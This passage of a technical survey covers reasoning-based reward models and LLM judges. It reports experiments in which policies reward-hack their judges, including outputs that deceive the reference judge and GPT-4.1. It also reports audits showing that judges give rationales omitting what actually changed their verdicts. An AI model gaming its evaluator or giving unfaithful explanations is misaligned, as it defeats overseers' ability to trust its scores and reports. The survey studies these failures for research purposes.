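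RM-R1 has no such safeguard in its reward, which checks one verdict in one order.

### Separating reasoning from extra training

RM-R1, unlike J1, has a version that learned from the same pairs without reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 in two stages, starting from Qwen-2.5 chat models in the main experiments. In the first stage, the model imitated 8,700 rationales written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About a quarter of these had reached the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote them after seeing the correct verdict. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs. The judge first had to decide whether a task was about chat or reasoning. For chat it wrote weighted criteria, and for reasoning it solved the problem itself before comparing the answers.

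The table shows the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training. The first three rows use all the data.

| Training | Reasons when judging? | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | No | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Rationales, then verdicts only | No | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Rationales, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
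| Verdicts only, 9,000 pairs | No | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Rationales only, same 9,000 pairs | Yes | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

With all the data, the reasoning judge scored an average of 3.8 points higher than the verdict-only judge. The judge in the second row helps explain why. It had also learned from Claude's and o3's rationales but was then trained to answer immediately, and it did hardly better than a judge that had never seen them. As in *GenPRM*, good rationales helped only a judge that could write its own, although the later training on verdicts may have erased some of what the second-row judge had learned from them.

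The reasoning version leads by 7.1 points on RMB but only 0.5 on RewardBench. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness, so the need for long calculations cannot explain the difference. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older and larger chat model with no special training as a judge, scores 72.3% on RMB. The model trained on verdicts alone may therefore have lost some general judgement that the reasoning version kept. This would fit Mahan and colleagues' results on unfamiliar data.

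Chen and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning without the borrowed rationales. On RewardBench, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 89.5%. The score rose to 90.1% when the model was also asked for criteria, and to 90.8% when it was asked for the type of task as well. Adding the imitation stage brought it to 91.4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although it produced two thirds of the total improvement.

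The verdict-only judge, however, scored 90.9% on RewardBench, as well as the best judge that had learned to reason without a teacher. At least on this benchmark, training a model on its own reasoning was no better than training it on the same kind of labels without reasoning.

The teacher's rationales made training steadier. Without them, the reward of a 14-billion-parameter judge dropped sharply near the end. The rationales also changed the judge's criteria. In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained without the rationales used relevance, completeness and clarity, and preferred a long bare list. The judge trained with them gave accuracy the most weight and rejected the list for including atypical symptoms, although one of these, loss of vision, can result from the disease.

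In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied only the token limit on reasoning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model several times on the same data, with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens that applied in both training and testing. Accuracy rose with the limit. This is a fairer test than cutting off a judge used to writing more, because each judge had practised within its limit. Higher limits may still have helped partly by letting more judgements finish. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a trained judge's score on another benchmark fell from 88.3% to 83.7% under a limit of 4,096 tokens, because some judgements never reached a verdict.

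### Judges trained in 2026

Experiments still commonly reward judges for correct verdicts, which a program can check. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), a judge reads a problem and a proposed solution and earns 1 if it correctly predicts whether a hidden label marks the solution right or wrong. Other work has changed which rationales the judge starts from and which pairs it learns from.

Li and colleagues applied the two-stage recipe to stories, where no answer key exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept an analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice. About 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs passed, and the model learned to imitate their analyses. The rest, which Gemini had misjudged or judged inconsistently, were used for reinforcement learning, together with pairs on which several models agreed. Reinforcement learning can use a human label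 even without a good explanation for it. The table shows agreement with screenwriters on 500 test pairs.

| Model size | Scalar model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

The largest judge agreed with the screenwriters more often than its teacher, Gemini, which agreed only 60.0% of the time. It could do so because the labels contain information about the screenwriters' taste that Gemini lacked. Reinforcement learning added 5 to 6 points, whereas J1 gained little on human preferences at 70 billion parameters. The contrast suggests that the source of the labels matters more for taste than the training method. The lead over the scalar models is harder to interpret, because those models barely beat guessing and something other than the lack of reasoning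 may have held them back.

Zhang and colleagues report the strongest results among these small general-purpose judges in *Beyond Length Scaling*. Their judge combined broad and deep rationales and averaged 79.4% over five benchmarks, with 4.3 points of that coming from reinforcement learning. A version that started from ordinary rationales gained 3.6 points from reinforcement learning and finished 2.5 points lower.

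On the same benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 averaged 70.1% after training on more than twice as many pairs, but it started from an older model, which could account for much of the difference. The choice of base model matters a great deal on these benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, two much more capable general models, averaged 87.2% and 86.4%.

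## Audits of the reasoning that judges write

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a judge gives a bad reason for a correct verdict. A user writes that their presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One answer comforts them and offers advice in a bulleted list. The other explains the physiology of anxiety and tells them to practise more. The judge picks the comforting answer, but its stated reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan. The choice may really have depended on the list, or it may have depended on the empathy, in which case the stated reason is inaccurate.

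Turning off a judge's reasoning does not show whether the reasons in a particular rationale are good or whether they led to the verdict.

### How a guess earns the reward

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a judge only for its verdict. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, spell out what this leaves open. Let $r$ be the rationale that a judge $\pi$ writes about a pair of answers $x$, and let $v^*$ be the labelled verdict. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is

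$$\sum_r \pi(r\mid x)\,\pi(v^*\mid x,r) = \pi(v^*\mid x).$$

The reward does not depend on the rationale, so two equally accurate judges earn the same reward even if one checks the facts and the other writes nonsense.

Like the filter used in bootstrapping, this reward lets lucky guesses through, and how many depends on the number of possible verdicts. If a judge reasons soundly about a share $s$ of the items and guesses among $m$ options on the rest, the share of rewarded rationales that are worthless is

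$$\frac{(1-s)/m}{s+(1-s)/m}.$$

If $s$ is one half and there are two options, a third of the rewarded rationales are worthless. For a math problem whose answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the share is 0.1%.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in real models. In mathematics, the models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. On pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing, the critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1's. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the critiques, including its own, by comparing them with the annotators' reasons.

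Shortcuts, such as preferring the longer answer, are a greater danger in training than lucky guesses, because a shortcut can agree with the labels almost as often as careful checking does. Lucky guesses alone do not make training favour bad reasoning, since a guess earns an average reward of 0.5 and a sound judgement earns close to 1.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the annotators' reasons a judge also gives. The researchers took 250 examples from each of HelpSteer3's four areas: general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the annotators' written explanations into separate points, dropping vague remarks and repetitions, and the researchers kept the examples with three to seven points. Each judge then listed its five most important reasons before giving its verdict.

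Another language model compares the two lists. It gives each human reason $i$ and judge's reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for how well they match. Each reason may count in only one match, so a single broad remark cannot earn credit for several specific points. The "rationale consistency" of a judgement is the best total score that any such matching $\pi$ achieves, divided by the number of human reasons $|R_h|$:

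$$\frac{1}{|R_h|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}.$$

In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The annotators preferred the second of two answers but noted four flaws across both. The first answer omits the name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and the second leaves out playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3 earned three of the four points because it counted the characters and pointed out the missing name and the second answer's omission. o3-mini earned none because it praised the second answer's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

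Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models reached only about 0.4. The measure seems stable. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores, and the judges' ranking was similar on 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators (rank correlation of 0.85).

A judge may give a valid reason that the annotators left out, so a low score does not prove that the reason is wrong. Lai and colleagues use a looser test: they check whether the rationale includes the decisive points in a reference explanation. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, and its last column gives the share of correct verdicts whose rationale failed the test.

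| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct, but reasons failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no thinking | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Thinking improved the reasons given by GPT-5 and Claude much more than it improved their accuracy, but it made DeepSeek's reasons worse. RRM-32B, the large judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, was trained on verdicts alone. It is about as accurate as Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model, but its reasons failed far more often. Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and graded the judges against them, so a judge whose reasoning resembles Gemini's has an advantage.

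### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained judges to give the annotators' reasons. Their reward multiplies a score for the reasons by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong:

$$R = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k\cdot \mathbb{I}(k)}_{\text{average precision}}\times \mathbb{I}(\text{correct verdict}).$$

Here $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. It scores (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the same two reasons come fourth and fifth, it scores (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. To score well, the judge therefore has to find the important reasons and list them first.

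The comparison judges were trained on the same pairs, but their reward depended only on the verdict. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons in knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasons × verdict | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
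| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons × verdict | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency, which measures how well those reasons match human ones, was 25% on HelpSteer3 before training, 21% after verdict-only training and 37% with the combined reward. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% after verdict-only training, but was almost zero with the combined reward. Most of the improvement in consistency did not carry over to creative writing, a new domain, where the combined reward raised it only from 23.9% to 25.3% and verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8%.

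The gains in accuracy do not prove that better reasons caused better verdicts, because the annotators' explanations gave the judge information that the comparison judges never received. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning, so a judge can evidently learn to write the right reasons without basing its verdicts on them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues reward critiques less strictly. A wrong verdict earns 0, a correct verdict earns 1, and a correct verdict with a good critique earns $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at most 1. A critique counts as good if its main points match those of the human critique with an F1 score above 0.5. A correct verdict with poor reasons therefore earns at least half the maximum, whereas under the other scheme it can earn nothing.

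They chose this measure after testing alternatives on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly whether each critique was right, it agreed with the labels 49% of the time. When it instead compared the critique's main points with those of the human critique, agreement rose to 86%. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement from 73% to 92%.

Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a scalar model predicted the reward, and the researchers kept retraining it as the judge's writing changed. The 7-billion-parameter judge's scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4%, not the 64.8% the paper reports. A judge trained without the critique reward averaged 61.6%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The benefit was clearer when the researchers used each judge to train a policy. Four other models rated the policy from the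 judge trained with the critique reward better in 52% of comparisons, and the other policy better in 39%.

The critique reward also had loopholes. An early version counted only how many of the humans' points the judge mentioned, so the judge learned to write far too many criticisms. Under the later measure, the judge began repeating the same criticism after long training, so the researchers told the grading model to check for repetition.

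Lai and colleagues tried a stricter reward, given only if both the verdict and the reasons pass. For Qwen3-14B, verdict-only training raised the share of correct verdicts with failed reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%, while the stricter reward lowered it to 29.2%. Verdict-only training hardly changed the 8-billion-parameter model's reasons, so it doesn't always make them worse.

Sun and colleagues grade rationales without a reference, because matching a reference does not test whether a rationale supports its own verdict. They check whether the claims are true and follow from one another, whether the rationale covers the important issues, and whether the verdict follows from what the rationale establishes. For the last check, they take the worst case for the verdict that the rationale allows. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and each comparison runs from −1 (B much better)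 to +1 (A much better). If a rationale establishes that A leads by at least 0.5 on accuracy but leaves clarity open, the lowest possible total is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so the stated reasons are not enough to justify choosing A.

They used the grades to build training pairs, including pairs in which both judgements reached the correct verdict but one gave better reasons. Qwen3-8B scored 76.2% on RM-Bench after this training, compared with 73.5% after training on verdicts from the same data. On JudgeBench, where a verdict counted only if it was correct in both orders, the scores were 52.0% and 48.3%. But a judge could still choose an answer first and then write a complete and valid argument for it.

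### Reasons that leave out what changed the verdict

Researchers can test what influences a judge's verdict by changing an irrelevant detail and keeping the answers the same. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels about authorship or origin to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels. For one kind of label on creative writing, the swap shifted six judges' rates of choosing the first answer by 9 to 71 percentage points, but the judges mentioned the label in their explanations in at most 5% of cases. On factual questions, two judges mentioned it about half the time, but the swap still shifted their choices by 32 and 37 points.

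The judges in this experiment wrote the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have produced the verdict. The test also used older judges and only 100 pairs per condition. It still shows that an explanation can omit something that changed the outcome.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use "rationalisation" to mean a plausible explanation that cites features which did not cause the decision. In their tests on summaries, irrelevant labels affected both the judges' verdicts and their explanations. Judges became much more stable when they had to write down evidence from the source first, could not edit it afterwards, and scored the summaries using only that evidence.

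Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint is a limited measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

When a judge writes its reasoning first, that text determines the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to use the probabilities of the verdict words to see whether a judge had considered other verdicts. This failed because the reasoning already stated a conclusion, which the verdict only copied. The final probabilities also cannot show whether the judge reached that conclusion while reasoning or before it wrote the first sentence.

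### Which steps change the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure when a model settles on its answer. They stop a chain of thought before and after a step, let the model finish it 50 times from each point, and count how often it reaches its original final answer. The step's importance is the change in that probability:

$$A = P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{after the step}) - P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{before the step}).$$

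In one geometry problem, the model wrote two remarks that look equally important in the text but had different effects. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, which changed nothing. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers tested whether language models could find the steps that mattered in solutions to mathematics problems, which were only about 2% of all steps. On their accuracy measure, a random ranking scores about 0.02, and even a ranking by true importance would score only about 0.5 to 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling on problems like those used to train critics for the task. The trained critics scored 0.28–0.30 on solutions with wrong final answers but only 0.07–0.10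 on solutions with right ones, perhaps because obvious mistakes are easier to spot than the step that made a solution work.

A step with no measured importance may still be logically necessary, but so predictable that the model would have made it anyway.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to judging, a small Qwen3 model read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and decided whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its chains of thought contained at least one step that mattered to the verdict. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, and only 15% of its chains contained such a step. In most of the cases with a hint, the answer was settled before the model wrote out its reasons.

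The same method could test a reward model's rationales by rerunning the judge from each sentence and recording when its verdict becomes predictable. None of the audits described here did this.

### When the judge reads the answerer's reasoning

Judges often assess answers that come with their own chain of thought, which might help a judge find a mistake or persuade it to overlook one. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess short answers with and without this reasoning and say whether they were certain that each answer was correct.

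The table shows results for 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, and 35.6% of them were correct. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the answer key.

| Judge | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with reasoning | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 41.2% | 63.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 72.0% | 51.8% | 56.8% |
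| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.0% | 67.4% | 61.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0% | 70.4% | 11.8% | 8.8% |

When shown the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of the wrong answers, up from 57% without it. The stronger judges changed much less, and DeepSeek-V3.1 became slightly more accurate.

The stronger judges did much worse when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 88.0% to 51.6% and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%, and both accepted many more wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when its answer is wrong. Such reasoning may mislead even judges that reject weaker arguments.

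With reasoning, Qwen3-8B's agreement on Qwen3-32B's answers to grade-school math problems rose from 81.6% to 95.6%, but 95.8% of those answers were correct, so a judge could score about that high by accepting nearly all of them. On 140 harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Qwen3-8B's agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9% with reasoning.

Fluency seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers inserted true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers instead of 48.6%, even though the answers were the same. All the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning, so the study does not show whether a judge that writes its own rationale would be harder to mislead.

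### What a person can check in a rationale

Unlike a scalar score, a written rationale contains claims that a person can check, such as that an answer exceeds 100 characters. A reader can also notice when the verdict does not follow from the stated reasons. This provides some oversight, especially if the judge has learned to cite specific evidence. Training the judge only on verdicts can weaken that oversight by making the reasons vaguer.

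Someone reading a judge's rationale cannot see an influence that the rationale omits. Swapping labels or the order of the answers is a better way to find such influences. If Du and colleagues' results for mathematical solutions also hold for judges and human readers, a reader also cannot reliably tell which sentences in the rationale mattered.

Reinforcement learning also produces far more judgements than people can read, so other models must do most of the checking. GPT-5-mini scored 49% on hand-labelled critiques, so this checking can be unreliable when the model has no human reasons for comparison. None of these audits measured whether reading a judge's rationales helps people catch more of its wrong verdicts than seeing the verdicts alone.

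## Experiments that train a model on a reasoning judge's scores

Benchmarks test a judge on answers collected in advance, whereas a policy trained on the judge's scores keeps moving towards answers that the judge overrates. A weakness that affects one benchmark item in a hundred can therefore end up affecting most of the answers the judge scores during training.

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the difference between the share accepted and the share correct as

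$$(1-a)\,f - a\,m.$$

Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and the judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The judge accepts 58% of the answers, close to the true 60%. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 90% of the time, the judge accepts 90% of all answers, although only 60% are correct. The judge's accuracy on this policy's answers has dropped from 90% to 58%. Its benchmark accuracy is still 90%, because neither the judge nor the benchmark has changed.

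To detect this reward hacking, researchers also grade the policy's answers with a measure not used in training, such as an answer key or a stronger judge, and check whether the two scores diverge.

Training also requires turning a pairwise verdict into a reward for a single answer. *RRC* (2026) describes a method in which the policy writes one comparison answer by always choosing the most probable token. The reward for any other answer is the probability that the judge prefers it to the comparison answer.

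### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges in training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on general user requests, which have no answer key. The researchers used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge, with its scores standing in for the opinion that a judge is supposed to predict. It scored each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges, and later used the reference judge to grade the policies trained on the smaller judges' scores.

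The smaller judges were Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning ones, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned from about 164,000 examples to output the score immediately. The reasoning ones, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's chain of thought and its score. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which a predicted score $\hat s$ earned

$$1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

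when the reference score was $s$. Predicting 6 instead of 8 therefore still earned 0.95. This stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

Before this training, Qwen3 models generally agreed with the reference judge more when they reasoned, but afterwards the difference was much smaller. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. Based on this test, a developer might well choose the 14-billion-parameter judge over the 4-billion one, which writes out its reasoning for each judgment.

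The researchers then used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. All three hacked every non-reasoning judge. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge dropped sharply. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed the reference score to peak higher, but even the largest did not prevent the drop, and neither did penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point.

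With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter judge reached 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The researchers read the outputs and found that these high scores came from text that deceived the reference judge and other judges, including GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard.

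The reasoning judges therefore did better only on a measure that had stopped tracking quality. The result for the smallest judges, with 1.7 billion parameters, is easier to interpret because the reference score did fall. Policies trained with the reasoning judge peaked higher and showed less severe reward hacking than those trained with the non-reasoning judge, but the policies still got worse as training continued.

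### What the successful judges had copied

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why some policies kept scoring well with the reference judge. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge before policy training, and how policies trained on that judge's scores then did with the reference judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
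| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Hacked the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Hacked the judge |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Hacked the judge |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Hacked the judge |
| 4B, copied reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, copied reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
| 8B, copied medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with low effort, worse than with high |
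| 8B, copied low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Hacked the judge more than with medium effort |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge does not predict how well training on that judge works. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics (lists of criteria the reference judge wrote for each request) had the highest agreement, but policies still hacked it. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one trained to copy the reference judge's reasoning led to high scores.

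Reasoning effort is the setting the reference judge used when writing the rationales that the smaller judge copied. The copied rationales averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Policies needed fewer steps to earn high rewards from the low-effort judge than from the medium-effort one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that judges benefit from supervision of their reasoning as well as their scores. But the policies succeeded by deception, which suggests a less favourable explanation: a judge that copies another judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to deceive the copy can also deceive the original. A non-reasoning judge learns the same scores in a different way, so its weaknesses differ more from the reference judge's, and exploiting them lowers the reference score. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the reference judge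 both supplied the judges' training data and graded the results.

Training with a reasoning judge also took a lot of compute. The policy ran on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, and the judge ran on another four of these machines. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used roughly 3,800 GPU-hours.

Pairwise judging takes even more compute. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. This requires 28 comparisons instead of 8 scores, and training took about six times as long on the same hardware. The researchers tried it with one policy and found the same pattern. The reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge. The policy scored well with the reference judge only after training on the reasoning judge, and its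 outputs again relied on deception.

### The opposite ranking in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) found that non-reasoning judges usually trained better policies in experiments with short stories. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

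The reference judge then labelled other pairs of stories, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to output just the verdict, while thinking judges learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct verdicts and no example rationales. At every size, the thinking judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judge did on a fixed test.

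Reinforcement learning was important for that result. A 4-billion-parameter thinking judge scored 60.0% before training, 60.7% after bootstrapping on its own rationales, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's rationales and 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

To train a policy, the researchers had it write two stories per prompt. The judge compared the stories in both orders, and the researchers usually dropped pairs with contradictory verdicts. They then trained the policy on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimisation and repeated the cycle with new stories. Every ten steps, they saved some of the policy's stories, and the reference judge compared them with stories from other policies and other stages of training. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

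The table shows the difference between the best ratings that policies reached with the two kinds of judge. Positive numbers favour the answer-only judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Difference in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
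| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and its average lead across all eight was 126 points. In five settings the interval excludes zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, and each setting had a single training run, so another run could give a noticeably different result.

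Policies trained on thinking judges also lost more after their peak, falling an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a thinking judge of the same size, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, but ratings that move in opposite directions like this are the usual sign of reward hacking.

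Even among thinking judges, the most accurate one did not produce the strongest policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, with 79.2% test accuracy, produced a stronger policy than the version from step 300, with 82.3%.

Larger judges generally helped, including judges larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. Gains from larger thinking judges were less consistent, and the 8-billion-parameter one led to a slightly higher rating than the 14-billion one, at 1,507 against 1,451. Across all settings, doubling the judge's size was associated with a rise of about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges. These estimates come from only 16 training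 runs, so the "scaling laws" in the title describe this experiment and may not predict the results of others.

### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, the judges that worked most like the reference judge did best. Liu and colleagues used a reference judge that reasoned, and the best judges had copied its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a reference judge that answered immediately, and the judges that usually did best also answered immediately. They note that their answer-only judges and reference judge may share preferences from their original training, which would inflate the ratings.

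A small check with another judge fits that suspicion. Qwen3-235B compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy at their best, and preferred the story from the policy trained with an answer-only judge in 42. With a split this even, 80 pairs are too few to confirm an advantage or rule one out. Highly rated policies could also write repetitively. When the policy and its answer-only judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak rating began with the same line.

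The thinking judges in the two studies were also trained differently. Those in the story experiment learned from verdicts alone, much like the reinforcement-only judges in the table above. Policies hacked both kinds, so reasoning that a judge developed through rewards for its verdicts did not protect it in either study. Raychev and colleagues, however, did not train policies with judges that copied the reference judge's reasoning.

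Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning, since the reasoning and non-reasoning judges were trained differently. To settle the question, researchers would have to combine each kind of judge with each kind of reference judge and have people rate the resulting answers.

### Twelve judge-policy pairs with an answer key

Checking solutions against an answer key avoids relying on a reference judge that has weaknesses of its own. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. Wang used eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 judge-policy pairs. The judge was given a problem and a solution, and the reward was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" without reasoning first.

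The next table shows results for the smaller policy on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps. The second column gives the judge's initial chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column shows how much the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose during training, as a share of the largest possible rise.

| Judge | Initial ranking accuracy | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Depth of hacking |
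|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 67% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 99% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 85% |

In all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, the judge accepted more answers after training. Accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairs, which is about the size of the sampling error on 200 problems. As a control, Wang trained the same policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy then improved by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it failed to improve when trained on their scores. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, within the margin of error, and might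 not have learned much in 150 steps from any reward.

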